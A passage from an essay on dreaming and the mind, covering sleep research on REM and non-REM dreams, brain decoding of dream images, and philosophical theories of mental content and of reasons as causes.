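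The effect lasts beyond the first weeks but shrinks. In *Motor cortex activity during sleep and wake movements sharpens across development* (2026), 74% of recorded motor cortex neurons responded to twitches in 12-day-old rats, compared with 24% in 24-day-old rats. Human infants complicate the link with REM sleep because they also twitch in non-REM sleep, and increasingly so over their first six months, according to *Do twitching and twitch-spindle coupling differ between N2 and N3 sleep* (2025). This evidence shows that twitches excite the cortex, but not that a brain develops badly without them. The evidence about retinal waves is stronger on this point because the wiring changed when experimenters altered the waves.

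Hobson's last major theory, which he called protoconsciousness, gives REM sleep a larger role. Hobson (2009) distinguished primary consciousness, meaning perception and emotion, which he ascribed to most mammals, from secondary consciousness, which depends on language and includes self-reflection. He proposed that REM sleep gives the brain a built-in virtual model of the world, with a self that acts in it, from before birth. After birth, the senses correct this model. Hong adds that a fetus may practise seeing in this way, although it has never seen anything.

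Protoconsciousness would explain why REM sleep is so common so early, but the same facts would also fit a theory in which the fetal brain exercises its circuits without any experience, as a retina presumably does when a wave of activity crosses it. Researchers can't ask a fetus whether it experiences anything, but they can try asking children.

### What children dream

David Foulkes, who had earlier shown how often people dream outside REM sleep, began studying children in his sleep laboratory in the late 1960s. Over several years, he woke them during the night and asked what had been happening. The few dreams that children under five reported were usually brief and static, such as an animal standing somewhere or the child asleep. From about five to seven, characters moved and did things. Children did not commonly appear in their own dreams as people who acted and had feelings until they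 were about seven or older, and it took a few more years for them to report dreams about as often as adults.

In Foulkes's research, the children who reported the most dreams were good at copying patterns with coloured blocks, but not especially good at talking. This suggests that dreaming depends on the ability to picture things, and it partly answers the sceptic who thinks that small children dream richly but lack the words to say so. The sceptic could still reply that the ability to picture things helps a child hold on to a dream long enough to describe it.

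Studies done at home have had different results. In 2015 Piroska Sándor and colleagues trained parents to interview their children in the morning. The children were about four to eight years old, and even the younger ones often described themselves as active in their dreams. Parents may unintentionally help a child tell a better story, but a three-year-old whom a stranger has just woken in a laboratory is not an ideal source of dream reports either.

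In adults too, it is hard to tell forgotten dreams from an absence of dreaming. In a review of dream research, Nir and Tononi consider the extreme possibility that people are conscious all night and forget nearly everything. People certainly forget many dreams, since those who think they rarely dream report many more when researchers wake them. But neurological patients who say they have stopped dreaming are no more likely to have memory disorders than patients who still dream, which suggests that at least some of them really have stopped.

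If Foulkes is even roughly right, REM sleep is most abundant when dreaming is poorest. Hobson accepted that dreams like an adult's do not appear before about age five, and perhaps not until eight. He could accept this because, in his theory, REM sleep prepares the brain for consciousness, and babies need not have dreams with a plot. But an account of how the brainstem produces REM sleep then leaves out much of how the student came to have such dreams, because she also had to learn to imagine during childhood.

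### Dreaming outside REM sleep

Adults also report dreaming outside REM sleep. Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025), in *A dream EEG and mentation database*, pooled 20 sets of recordings covering 2,643 awakenings of 505 people. Of these awakenings, 1,550 had both a known sleep stage and a clear report. Sleepers described an experience after 81% of awakenings from REM sleep, 56% from the middle stage of non-REM sleep and 48% from the deepest stage, though this last figure rests on only 64 awakenings. The rate was highest, at 88%, for awakenings just after people fell asleep.

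Wong and colleagues counted any experience that the sleeper could recall, including a bare thought, so the figures do not mean that half of deep sleep contains story-like dreams. But they cite evidence that dreams at sleep onset can be as vivid and bizarre as REM dreams, though shorter, and that REM and non-REM dreams may be indistinguishable towards morning. This evidence challenges the AIM model, which attributes much of the strangeness of dreams to a chemical balance characteristic of REM sleep. People also dream under anaesthetics, although the review *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (2026) found only seven studies of brain activity during these dreams.

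Dreaming may depend on the state of one part of the brain rather than on one stage of sleep. In *The neural correlates of dreaming*, Siclari, Baird and colleagues (2017) recorded sleepers' electrical brain activity through 256 electrodes and woke them many times a night. When people woken from non-REM sleep reported an experience, slow activity just before waking had been weaker in a region at the back of the brain, which the researchers call a "hot zone", than when they reported none. The same difference appeared in REM sleep.

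They then tried to predict reports from seven new volunteers. A computer monitored the hot zone during non-REM sleep, and the researchers woke the sleeper when the signal passed a threshold for either dreaming or not dreaming. After they discarded faulty recordings, the prediction was right for 54 of 62 awakenings, or 87%. Always guessing "dreaming" would have been right 61% of the time, since 38 of the 62 awakenings produced a dream report.

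Ruby (2020), in *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, objects that the study found signs of dream recall, not of dreaming. A sleeper who reports nothing may have dreamed and forgotten, and no one knows exactly when a remembered dream took place. Siclari and colleagues can partly answer this with the people who were sure they had been dreaming but could remember nothing about it. Their hot zones had shown the same drop in slow activity, so the drop does not depend on remembering what a dream was about, though it might still depend on remembering having dreamed.

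Ruby also complains that fourteen earlier studies of this kind had produced inconsistent results, and that a later one with a blind analysis found no difference. The pooled database gives weak support for an electrical marker. Wong and colleagues trained a program to use data from three electrodes to tell awakenings with an experience from those without. Given one random awakening of each kind, the program scores the one with an experience higher about 70% of the time in REM sleep and 59% in non-REM sleep, where chance would be 50%. The support may be weak because three electrodes are too few.

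Even a perfect marker of dreaming would not explain how the brain produces dreams. Siclari and colleagues observed the hot zone but did not intervene on it. Damage to part of it can end dream reports, which suggests that it contributes to dreaming. But the sleep researcher Robert Stickgold said in The Scientist's *Scientists identify more precise neural correlates of dreaming* that crediting consciousness in sleep to this region alone was like explaining a signature by the thumb and index finger.

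The study also looked at dream content to a limited extent. When seven trained volunteers dreamed of faces in REM sleep, they had more fast activity in an area that responds to faces in waking life. When their dreams included speech, they had more in an area for understanding language. Other researchers have tried to decode dream images in more detail. Using the results of Siclari and colleagues, one could perhaps guess that the student had seen a face on the platform, but not whose face it was or why she had dreamed of it.

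### What dreams might be for

The function of dreaming might explain more about what people dream, if that function favoured some contents over others. The Finnish psychologist Antti Revonsuo proposed that dreaming evolved to rehearse responses to threats. His theory does address content, since it predicts that dreams will contain more danger than chance would produce. But it fits a dream about a predator better than one about a missed train. A defender could include social and practical threats, but if any worry counts as a threat, the theory comes close to the claim that people dream about their worries.

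Other proposals concern learning. Sleep helps people to retain what they have learned, and dreams might be part of the process or a by-product of it. Hobson and Friston argue that the brain simplifies its model of the world during sleep. They borrow a formula from statistics:

> free energy = complexity − accuracy

Accuracy is how well a model accounts for the data, and complexity is, roughly, how far it must depart from its starting assumptions to do so. A good model has low free energy. During sleep the senses supply hardly any data, so the brain can improve its model only by reducing complexity, for example by weakening redundant connections. Similarly, someone who has drawn a wiggly line through every point on a graph can smooth it without collecting new points, and the smoother line will often predict the next point better.

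The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has suggested that the strangeness of dreams helps with the same problem. Engineers sometimes distort the examples they use to train neural networks, because a network that fits its examples too closely does badly on new ones, a problem called overfitting. Dreams might protect the brain from overfitting by giving it experiences unlike those of the day. On this theory, the student benefits from dreaming of something that did not happen on Monday, whether it is a train or a swimming pool.

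### Why she dreamed of a train

The student's flatmate, who dreamed about a swimming pool on the same night, may have been in the same sort of brain state, at the same point in the AIM model's three dimensions. By Lipton's test, that shared state cannot explain why the student dreamed of a train and her flatmate did not, but it can explain why both dreams were vivid and disjointed and why neither woman realised she was asleep.

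Hobson applied the distinction between form and content to one of his own dreams. In their 2014 paper, he and his colleagues describe a dream from 2011 in which he calmly watched a series of executions that he had arranged in an elegant apartment, then found himself holding a crude rifle and began to worry about the police. In their formal analysis, they list clear images, no idea of where he was, and no suspicion that he was dreaming, and they attribute his later worry to a probable increase in frontal activity. On content, he remarks only that the dream was unusual for him and that he had to take responsibility for it. Yet the explanation of his worry is incomplete without the content. More frontal activity might explain why he began to reflect, but he reflected on the police because, in the dream, he had just had several people killed.

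Some of Hobson's claims concern more than the form of dreams. In one of the studies he cited in 2009, judges could not sort dream reports by dreamer. This is limited evidence that dreams reveal little about the individuals who have them, because the researchers had removed identifying details such as the names of friends and relatives, which are among the details most likely to reflect a dreamer's own concerns. Domhoff's claim about psychological portraits concerns long series of dreams, so a failure to match single reports doesn't refute it. Hobson and Friston speculate that people forget their dreams because dreams contain no new information. Even if this is true, a dream could still matter to the dreamer.

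*The activation-synthesis hypothesis of dreams*, an early reply in the journal that published the theory, objected that science had found no well-defined correspondence between states of mind and states of the brain, so nobody could draw conclusions about the meaning or motive of dreams from neurobiology. This objection applies equally to the conclusion that dreams have no meaning. An automatic brainstem signal may well count against Freud's idea that a wish sets off every dream, but it does not show what shapes the dream once it has started.

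We also cannot always tell from the outside which parts of a dream belong to its form. An interpreter might connect the student's bag repeatedly coming open with her fear of failing the exam. But Kahn notes that dreamers often try to do something and cannot, such as dialling a telephone number or braking a car, and Hobson attributes this loss of control to the state of the sleeping brain. The bag may have come open even if she had no exam. To find out, researchers could compare how often students' actions go wrong in dreams before exams and during the holidays. If there were no difference, the theory of form would have explained a detail that seemed personally significant.

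The word "synthesis" raises a harder problem. Hobson and his co-authors wrote in 2000 that forebrain regions attempt to produce a coherent experience from chaotic signals, and Kahn writes of a human need to connect and make sense of scattered elements. Kahn compares this process to termites building a nest without an architect. Each termite responds to what others have already built, and together they produce pillars and arches. But while physical forces determine whether an arch stands, a platform goes with a train because of what the two images are about. If the forebrain selects images that make sense together, the theory of form has relied on content without explaining it.

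Hobson could give "coherent" a purely causal reading. The student has often seen platforms and trains together, so activity in the cells that store one tends to excite the cells that store the other, and no part of her brain has to interpret anything. The exam is harder to explain, because she has never sat one at a station. The link might be alarm. If worrying about Thursday produces much the same bodily state as running for a train she once missed, the worry could revive her memory of the train. Kahn says his theory doesn't predict which memories will appear, so this explanation would have to come from elsewhere. It would also take for granted that the revived memory was of a train.

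## Content: can a mechanism explain what a word or a dream image is about?

The student dreamed of a train although there was no train near her bed. In 1874 the German philosopher Franz Brentano argued that this directedness toward an object distinguishes minds from everything else. Anyone who fears or imagines must fear or imagine something, but it need not exist, as when a child is afraid of a dragon. Philosophers call this feature intentionality, though it has no special connection with doing things on purpose.

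The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that beliefs can be false and perceptions illusory, and that many philosophers think a state that could never misrepresent anything would not represent anything either. A brain-based explanation of content therefore has to account for mistakes as well as thoughts about absent things.

A red octagon means "stop" because people agreed that it should. Thoughts can't all get their content this way, since people need thoughts to agree on anything, and infants seem to think before they can speak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, philosophers who want a natural explanation therefore try to say what gives a brain state its content without mentioning anyone's interpretation of it.

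### Reading dreams from brain scans

Neuroscientists can already tell something about a dream from a brain scan, which may suggest that they have found its content. In *Neural Decoding of Visual Imagery During Sleep*, Horikawa, Tamaki and colleagues (2013) had three people sleep in an fMRI scanner. They woke each person soon after sleep began, asked what the person had been seeing, and repeated this until each had given at least 200 reports of visual experiences. They then grouped the objects and scenes in the reports into about 20 categories per person, so that "bus" and "automobile", for example, both counted as cars.

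Next, the same people looked at pictures of these categories while awake, and a program learned to tell from activity in the visual cortex which category they were looking at. The researchers then applied the program to the nine seconds of brain activity before each awakening. Horikawa and Kamitani report in *睡眠中の脳活動パターンからの夢の内容の解読*, a summary in Japanese, that the program told the two categories apart significantly better than chance in 137 of 405 pairs. At the conventional 5% threshold, we would expect about 20 such pairs by luck. The program could detect whether a category was present for 18 of 60 categories.

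Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Figure Out What You See While You're Dreaming* reports that the dream predictions were 60% accurate, where guessing between two categories would give 50%. Scientific American's *Scientists Read Dreams* reports an earlier, higher figure from Kamitani of 75 to 80% for predicting whether something such as a man was in the dream. The predictions were better than chance but fell far short of a full account of anyone's dream.

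Later decoders produce sentences. *Mapping meaning in the brain's language* (Brouwer, 2025) describes a move beyond decoding the meanings of single words. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin scanned people for 16 hours each while they listened to stories. Their decoder used a language model to propose word sequences and kept those whose predicted brain activity best matched the recording. When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet", which kept the gist but changed "I" to "she".

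A decoder can succeed, even perfectly, without anyone knowing why a brain state has its content. Suppose a program learned from thousands of supermarket photographs which barcode goes with which product. It could identify baked beans by their barcode and hardly ever be wrong. But the barcode stands for baked beans because a manufacturer registered it, which the photographs don't show. Horikawa's program similarly learned from pictures that people had already sorted into categories.

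Horikawa and Kamitani (2017) acknowledge in *Hierarchical Neural Representation of Dreamed Objects Revealed by Brain Decoding* that it is not always clear which features of the brain activity a decoder relies on. They reanalysed scans from two of the sleepers using an artificial neural network that recognises objects in photographs. The dream activity matched the network's middle and higher layers, which respond to more complex features than the early ones. Decoders of this kind are also limited by what researchers give them. The magazine *I, Science* explains that a reconstructed image comes from the closest matches in a set of existing images and isn't a copy of the thought.

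In the 2013 study, a program trained on data from people who were awake and looking at pictures also worked on people who were asleep. So seeing a car and dreaming of one must have some brain activity in common, at least at sleep onset. Perhaps the student's dream image was of a train because it reused a brain state that trains cause when she is awake.

### Reliable causes

A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Dennis Stampe used this kind of example in 1977 to argue that causes matter more to representation than likeness does. In the simplest causal theory, a brain state means "horse" if and only if horses always cause it.

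On a dark night, however, a farmer may see a cow and think "horse". We would call this a mistake, but on the simple theory, cows on dark nights now also cause the state, so it must mean "horse or cow on a dark night", and the farmer was right. The same reasoning turns every other mistake into a correct thought. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous as the disjunction problem, after the "or" in the unwanted meaning.

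Fred Dretske tried to solve it with a strict notion of information. A state R indicates a condition F only if F holds and, given R and normal background conditions,

> P(F | R) = 1

Spots indicate measles only if the patient has measles, so indication can't be wrong. To explain how a representation can be wrong, Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A child might acquire a "horse" state by learning from horses seen in daylight. Once the state has the function of indicating horses, it is in error when a cow triggers it.

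Fodor replied that learning has no clear end. The toddler's parents may correct her use of "more" for months, during which she also uses it correctly. And if a cow had appeared on a dark night during the child's training, it would also have triggered the "horse" state. The training therefore fits "horse or cow on a dark night" as well as "horse". We could add that the teacher meant the child to learn about horses, but then the child's content would depend on the teacher's, which also needs explaining.

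Fodor's own solution, the asymmetric dependence theory, concerns how the causes depend on one another. A state means "horse" if:

1. it is a law that horses cause the state;
2. anything else that causes the state does so only because horses do, while horses would cause it even if these other things didn't;
3. this dependence holds now, and is not just a fact about how the state arose.

Cows satisfy the second condition because they trigger the state only when someone takes them for horses. The third condition excludes cases such as a dog that salivates at a bell because it once salivated at food. Without this condition, we might have to say that salivating means food.

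The theory also seems to allow for thoughts about absent things. A quiz question about vehicles that run on rails makes people think of trains, but only because trains themselves make people think of trains. Worry about an exam might bring a train to the student's mind in the same way. But suppose a burst of signals from her brainstem excited the relevant cells directly. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected in 1994 that a drug or a microelectrode could trigger almost any brain state, whether or not the usual object could. A brainstem burst in REM sleep is much like a microelectrode. It could still cause the state if trains no longer did, so Fodor's second condition fails. Dreams are therefore a common natural case of an objection that might have seemed far-fetched.

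### The frog and the fly

If causes cannot separate correct uses of a state from mistaken ones, biological functions might. Karen Neander defined a trait's function as what earlier traits of the same type did that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour them. Philosophers call this a selected effect. For example, *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* explains that the function of salivary glands is to secrete saliva because natural selection favoured them for doing so. A damaged gland still has this function, although it cannot perform it. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that explain content by functions, uses this fact to explain how a brain state can misrepresent the world, much as a gland can fail to work.

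A frog shoots out its tongue when a small dark thing moves across its field of view. This catches flies, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet. Its visual cells might be signalling a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. In the ponds where frogs evolved, these nearly always occurred together, so it is hard to say which one natural selection shaped the cells to detect.

Ruth Millikan answers by looking at the parts of the frog that use the signal. The function of the muscles that catch prey is to get the frog fed. When they did this in the past, and so helped frogs survive, the signal corresponded to food, which did not have to be a fly or any particular colour. So, for Millikan, the signal means "frog food, here, now", and it is false when a pellet triggers it. Neander looks instead at the visual system that produces the signal. She argues that its function is to respond to small,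 dark, moving things, and that this is how neuroscientists explain the frog's vision. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly, even though it gets no food.

Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some of them detect red, which they enjoy. Every morning they climb a hill to look at the red dawn, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at that hour. Natural selection spreads the mutation only because it keeps them away from the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state that red triggers in the kimu means something like "no snorf here", not "red", even though the kimu may know nothing about snorf.

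Perhaps nothing about frogs or kimu settles such questions. This may not matter much for frogs, but it matters more for people, because the student can tell the difference between missing a train and missing a long object that stops at platforms.

Trains are too recent for natural selection to have given anyone a mechanism for detecting them, so defenders of teleosemantics extend the idea of a function to learning. A brain connection might have a function because the brain kept it after it proved useful. Millikan adds that a mechanism for producing new things can pass on its function to them. For example, a chameleon's skin may take on a pattern no chameleon has shown before, but the pattern still has the function of matching the chameleon's surroundings.

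This approach deals fairly well with the dreamt train. The student's muscles were slack, so her body didn't use the image to catch a train. But an idle organ keeps its function, and the image can likewise keep the content it acquired by being useful in waking life. The image misrepresented her surroundings, which fits her belief that she was on a platform. A dreamt dragon is harder to explain, since no one has ever benefited from detecting one. Its content might come from simpler parts, such as wings and fire, each with its own history, but then we need to know how the parts combine.

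A more radical objection is to making content depend on history at all. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling an exact physical copy of him. According to most versions of teleosemantics, the copy's brain states are about nothing because they have no history. If lightning made a copy of the student on Monday night, the copy would wake up as upset as she did and say the same things at breakfast. Some defenders of teleosemantics accept that the copy's dream was about nothing, because they think such copies don't occur and a theory of actual brains need not fit our intuitions about them.

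### Inferences, tasks and glosses

Conceptual-role theories explain a mental state's content by what the state leads to in the mind, rather than by what causes it. Understanding "and", for example, involves little more than being able to infer "it's wet" from "it's cold and it's wet", and to combine two separate claims into one. On these theories, other concepts also get their content from the inferences that connect them. "Train" would mean what it does because people who think of a train infer that it runs on rails, leaves at a set time and may leave without them. So someone could think about a train when none is present, or about dragons even though they don't exist.

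Conceptual-role theorists have difficulty saying which inferences determine a concept's content. If all of them do, the student and her flatmate never share a thought about trains, since they surely believe different things about them, and the student's concept changes whenever she reads a new timetable. If only some do, we need a principle for choosing them, and the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there is none. Dreams make the choice more difficult. A dreamt train can become a boat without the dreamer noticing anything wrong, so her concept of a train doesn't have its usual inferential connections while she dreams. A conceptual-role theorist could appeal to the connections it has in waking life.

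The British philosopher Nicholas Shea combines several of these ideas in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). He starts with the outcomes an organism reliably produces because evolution, learning or its own survival has stabilised them. He then asks which relations between the organism's internal states and the world explain this success, and holds that those relations fix the states' content. They may be correlations, like the one between the frog's signal and food, or correspondences of structure, like the one between a map and a city.

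Place cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in particular locations. *The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation* (Miłkowski, 2017) describes a 2013 experiment in which Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from as many as 250 of these cells at once while rats searched for food. Before a rat set off, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from its current position to a known goal, and the rat then took that path. On Shea's account, the order of firing represents an order of places because the correspondence between them helps explain how the rat reaches its goal. The rat hasn't yet taken the path when the cells fire, so its brain represents something that hasn't happened, as the student's did.

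It is harder to say what the student's brain succeeded in doing on Monday night. If Domhoff is right that dreaming has no function, it may not have succeeded in anything. Shea could say that the image keeps the content it has in waking life, but he limits his account to representations below the level of conscious thought, so it does not directly apply to her dream.

Frances Egan doubts that content belongs to the mechanism. In her view, a computational theory of vision explains what a circuit does by specifying the mathematical function it computes. When scientists add that the circuit represents an edge or a fly, they supply a gloss that connects the mathematics with what the animal does in its surroundings. They might say a frog's circuit represents "food" when studying how frogs survive and "small dark thing" when studying their eyes. Neither description is uniquely correct, so on this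 view the dispute between Millikan and Neander about the frog has no single right answer.

Miłkowski thinks content does more for scientists than this. Pfeiffer and Foster could not have found the rats' code without asking which features of the surroundings the cells might represent, and any model of the hippocampus has to fit their answer. Egan could accept that a gloss is useful in this way. Her view is harder to extend to the student, who was afraid of missing a train before anyone had described her brain. And if scientists' own thoughts had content only as a gloss, someone else would have to supply that gloss, and so on. Egan can avoid this regress by confining her claim to the circuits that computational theories describe, but then it does not explain what the student's dream was about.

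### Twin Earth

Nearly all these theories refer to something outside the brain, such as horses, flies or a history of learning. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam offered a general argument that no theory of meaning can do without the outside world. It has five steps:

1. Imagine a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers, which people there call "water", isn't H₂O but a different compound, XYZ.
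2. In 1750, before anyone could tell the two apart, a man on Earth named Oscar has a double on Twin Earth whose brain is in exactly the same state.
3. When Oscar says "water" he refers to H₂O, and when his double says it he refers to XYZ.
4. Words that refer to different things have different meanings.
5. So two people can be in the same brain state and mean different things.

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and reference*, concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head", a view called externalism. He first applied the argument only to words, but later accepted that it applies to thoughts as well (New Statesman, 2025). In *Putnam on Mind and Meaning* (1992), the philosopher John McDowell concluded that if knowing what "water" means is a state of mind, and this knowledge settles what the word refers to, then the mind isn't in the head either.

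The second step is false as it stands, because brains are mostly water. Choosing another substance easily fixes this, and Putnam also used aluminium and molybdenum. The third step is more controversial. The American philosopher John Searle replied that Oscar and his double both mean something like "the same stuff as this", said of the liquid around them. This condition is in both their heads, but it picks out different liquids in different places, much as "my mother" picks out different women when different people say it. Wenzel's *Where After All Are the Meanings?* defends Searle's side. Putnam could accept Searle's account and still say that what Oscar refers to depends on where he is.

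Chomsky doubts that "water" simply refers to H₂O. Tea may contain a higher proportion of H₂O than a muddy river, but we call only the river water. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (1982), Putnam wrote that he would translate the Twin Earth word as "water" and sometimes add a footnote, depending on why he was translating. He thought the liquids differ whatever we say about them, but he allowed a translator's purposes to affect whether the words count as the same.

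Suppose the student, too, has a double, who lives on a planet where the things people call "trains" are animals that everyone has always mistaken for machines. By Putnam's reasoning, the double has never thought or dreamed about trains. Yet her dream would feel the same as the student's and frighten her as much. Some philosophers therefore distinguish reference, which depends on the surroundings, from "narrow" content, which doubles share. A psychologist trying to understand why the dream was upsetting might need only narrow content.

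This distinction also helps with the neuroscientist Peter Hagoort's claim that meanings are in the head. In *The meaning making mechanism(s) behind the eyes and between the ears*, Hagoort (2019) asks where meaning is, what it is, what "mechanism" means, and what the mechanisms of meaning are. He distinguishes the meanings of single words, which people retrieve from memory, from those of whole utterances, which they construct as they go. He thinks a mechanism has to cover both the functions involved and the neurons that carry them out, and that patterns of brain activation alone explain little. He sketches how areas around the temporal and parietal lobes might work with the lower frontal cortex to interpret what someone says.

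Hagoort's mechanisms could explain how the toddler's father understands "more milk" as a request for the milk in front of him. They could do so without explaining why "milk" refers to milk, which Putnam argued depends on facts outside the head. Oscar and his double would retrieve and combine their words in the same way. Hagoort's and Putnam's claims conflict only if we assume that meaning is a single thing.

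### Rabbits and sums

Quine's argument has a more radical conclusion than Putnam's. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit". Quine's reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. What people mean can depend only on how they are disposed to respond in situations that others can observe.
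2. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit, and vice versa.
3. If the linguist adjusts the translation of words such as "same" to suit, "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" will fit every response equally well.
4. So there is no fact about which of them "gavagai" means.

The first premise seems too strict, because we can find evidence in the brain that we can't find in behaviour. A comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* points out that our visual system seems to track whole objects. If we could find out whether it treats a penny as one thing or as two undetached halves, we would have some reason to prefer one interpretation. Quine could reply that the tracking system needs interpreting too. But if it follows the rabbit as a unit and has no separate signal for its parts, "rabbit" is the simpler description of what it tracks.

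The American philosopher Saul Kripke found a related problem in Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another operation, "quus":

> x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
>
> x quus y = 5, otherwise

If so, you should have answered 5. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke develops the sceptic's argument along these lines:

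1. If you meant plus, some fact about you must make this so, and must make 125 the answer you ought to give.
2. All your past answers fit quus as well as plus.
3. Facts about how you would answer don't help. People make mistakes in long sums, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. In any case, what you would say may not be what you ought to say.
4. A rule or image in your mind doesn't help either, because you could interpret it in more than one way.
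5. So no fact about you, including any fact about your brain, makes it true that you meant plus.

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts this and appeals to the community instead. We say that someone means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with ours often enough, and we correct her when they don't. This would explain how the toddler can use "more" wrongly, since her parents can correct her. It helps less with dreams, which nobody else can check.

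Miłkowski discusses a simple version of the problem in an electrical circuit that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high, and a low voltage otherwise. If high stands for "true", the circuit computes "and". If low stands for "true", the same circuit computes "or". We could know everything about the wiring and still not know which one it computes. Miłkowski proposes looking at what the circuit is connected to. If it makes a device act only when two sensors have both detected something, it is probably computing "and". He admits that such questions take a lot of experimenting and may sometimes have no answer.

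Miłkowski concludes that causal and semantic accounts of computation are not rivals. Some computations have no meaning, and a mechanist can describe those by their causes alone. Where a mechanism has the job of representing something, its content belongs in the description of what we want to explain and helps us decide between models of how it works. But he doesn't try to explain in this paper what gives a state its content, so he shows that the two kinds of account can work together, not that a causal account can produce a semantic one.

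A defender of teleosemantics can reply to Kripke's sceptic that a person learns to add because adding works, for example when she shares out sweets or counts change. Her past successes all fit quus too, but the special rule for numbers from 57 upwards contributed nothing to them. Addition alone explains every success, which is a reason to say that she learned addition. The sceptic may ask why the simplest explanation should settle what she ought to say next, and no answer to that is generally accepted. But if the sceptic were right, adding the outside world to our account of the brain wouldn't settle what words or dreams are about. There would be no fact about whether the student dreamed of a train, and few philosophers are willing to accept that.

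### The train or the exam

Most of these theories offer some reason to say that the student's dream was about a train, but using them to show that the dream was about her exam is much harder. The exam may well have been one of the dream's causes, but a cause isn't always part of the content. If a man sleeps through his alarm clock and the sound makes him dream of church bells, his dream is about bells even though the alarm caused it.

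If students reliably dreamed of missing trains before exams, such a dream would be a sign of an exam, as spots are a sign of measles. Spots can't misrepresent measles, but a dream that was about the exam, in the way a metaphor can be, could be wrong about it. It might show the student failing when she was going to pass. An interpreter would need to match the train with the exam, its departure with failure, and perhaps an open bag with her revision. Many such schemes would fit equally well, as Quine argued about translations, and we would need some fact about the student that made one of them correct.

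When people use a metaphor in conversation, they usually intend their listeners to take it in a certain way. The student had no listener when she dreamed on Monday night. She may have connected the train with the exam only on Tuesday morning, while telling her flatmate about the dream, in which case the exam is part of the dream's personal significance but not its original content. Or her fear of failing may have led her to dream of the train because of what missing it would mean to her, which would make the fear a motive for the dream.

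## Motives: are the wants behind a dream or a word its causes?

If the student's fear of failing moved her to dream of a missed train, the fear seems to have been one of the dream's causes. In the 1950s many philosophers would have denied this, because they thought a motive could not cause anything. They argued mainly about actions. Saying "more" is an action in a way that dreaming is not, so the toddler is the simpler case.

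### Wanting and believing

We usually explain what people do by what they want and believe. In Boag's general form, a person does A because she desires B and believes that doing A leads to B. The girl says "more" because she wants milk and believes that saying it will get her some. The belief alone is not enough. Her father also knows that the word gets a cup filled, but he doesn't say it because he doesn't want milk.

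Donald Davidson, who imagined the lightning in the swamp, developed this model in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He called the want and the belief together the "primary reason" for an action. The want can be any favourable attitude, from a lifelong love of children to a sudden urge to drink a can of paint. A primary reason explains an action only under some descriptions. Suppose a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, and unknowingly warns a prowler that someone is at home. He has performed one action, but his reason explains why he turned on the light and not why he warned the prowler. Similarly, the girl may ask for milk and wake her baby brother with the same word, but her wanting milk explains only the request.

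Davidson then made the claim that his opponents disputed, which is that the primary reason causes the action.

### The logical-connection argument

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and he did more than anyone to change philosophers' minds. A. I. Melden had put the case against causes forcefully in *Free Action* (1961). Cam (1978), in *The Logical Connection Argument*, separates several versions of it, which run roughly as follows:

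1. A cause and its effect are distinct, so we can conceive of either one occurring without the other. Philosophers credit this principle to David Hume.
2. It must therefore be possible to describe the cause without mentioning the effect.
3. A desire is always a desire for something, and we identify it by what it is for. We cannot describe a driver's desire to raise his arm without mentioning the raising of his arm.
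4. So the desire does not cause the action.

Much depends on how strictly we take the second step. On the mildest reading that Cam distinguishes, we only need some description of the cause other than "the cause of this effect". Without one, "A causes B" would mean only that the thing that produces B produces B. On the strictest reading, we must be able to describe the cause by its intrinsic properties, without mentioning anything else. The girl's desire for milk easily passes the mild test, since "wanting milk" does not mention saying "more", but it fails the strict test because milk is something other than the desire.

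Melden thought that motives explain actions in another way. When we learn that the driver raised his arm because he wanted to signal a turn, we learn that he was signalling. On this view, we have only described the action more fully and have not found a separate event that came before it.

Davidson replied that we can describe an event more fully by citing its cause. Calling a man's injury a burn, for example, describes it better because it mentions what caused it. He also rejected the second step of the argument, because whether one event caused another depends on the events, while whether a sentence about them is trivially true depends on how we describe them. If A caused B, then "the cause of B caused B" is both trivial and true, and its triviality doesn't stop A from having caused B.

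An opponent could still complain that explaining an action by a desire tells us very little, like saying that a tablet dissolved because it was soluble. Davidson agreed that we would learn more from the tablet's crystal structure. But we define solubility by a single test, whereas a desire can show in many ways. A girl who wants milk may also stare at the jug and cry when someone puts it away. Cam thinks Davidson failed to refute philosophers who define wanting as a disposition to act, but did not need to, because the descriptions of a cause and its effect can be logically connected. *Functional Explanations* (2014) similarly accepts a conceptual connection between reasons and actions and holds that there may be a causal one too.

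Another objection was that causes require laws, and there is no law that people who want milk say "more". Davidson answered that a causal claim implies only that some law covers the two events under some description. A hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, but nobody would look for a law connecting events on page 5 with events on page 13. The laws that connect wants with actions may likewise describe them in the terms of neurology or physics. Whether the wants would then still have a causal role is a further question.

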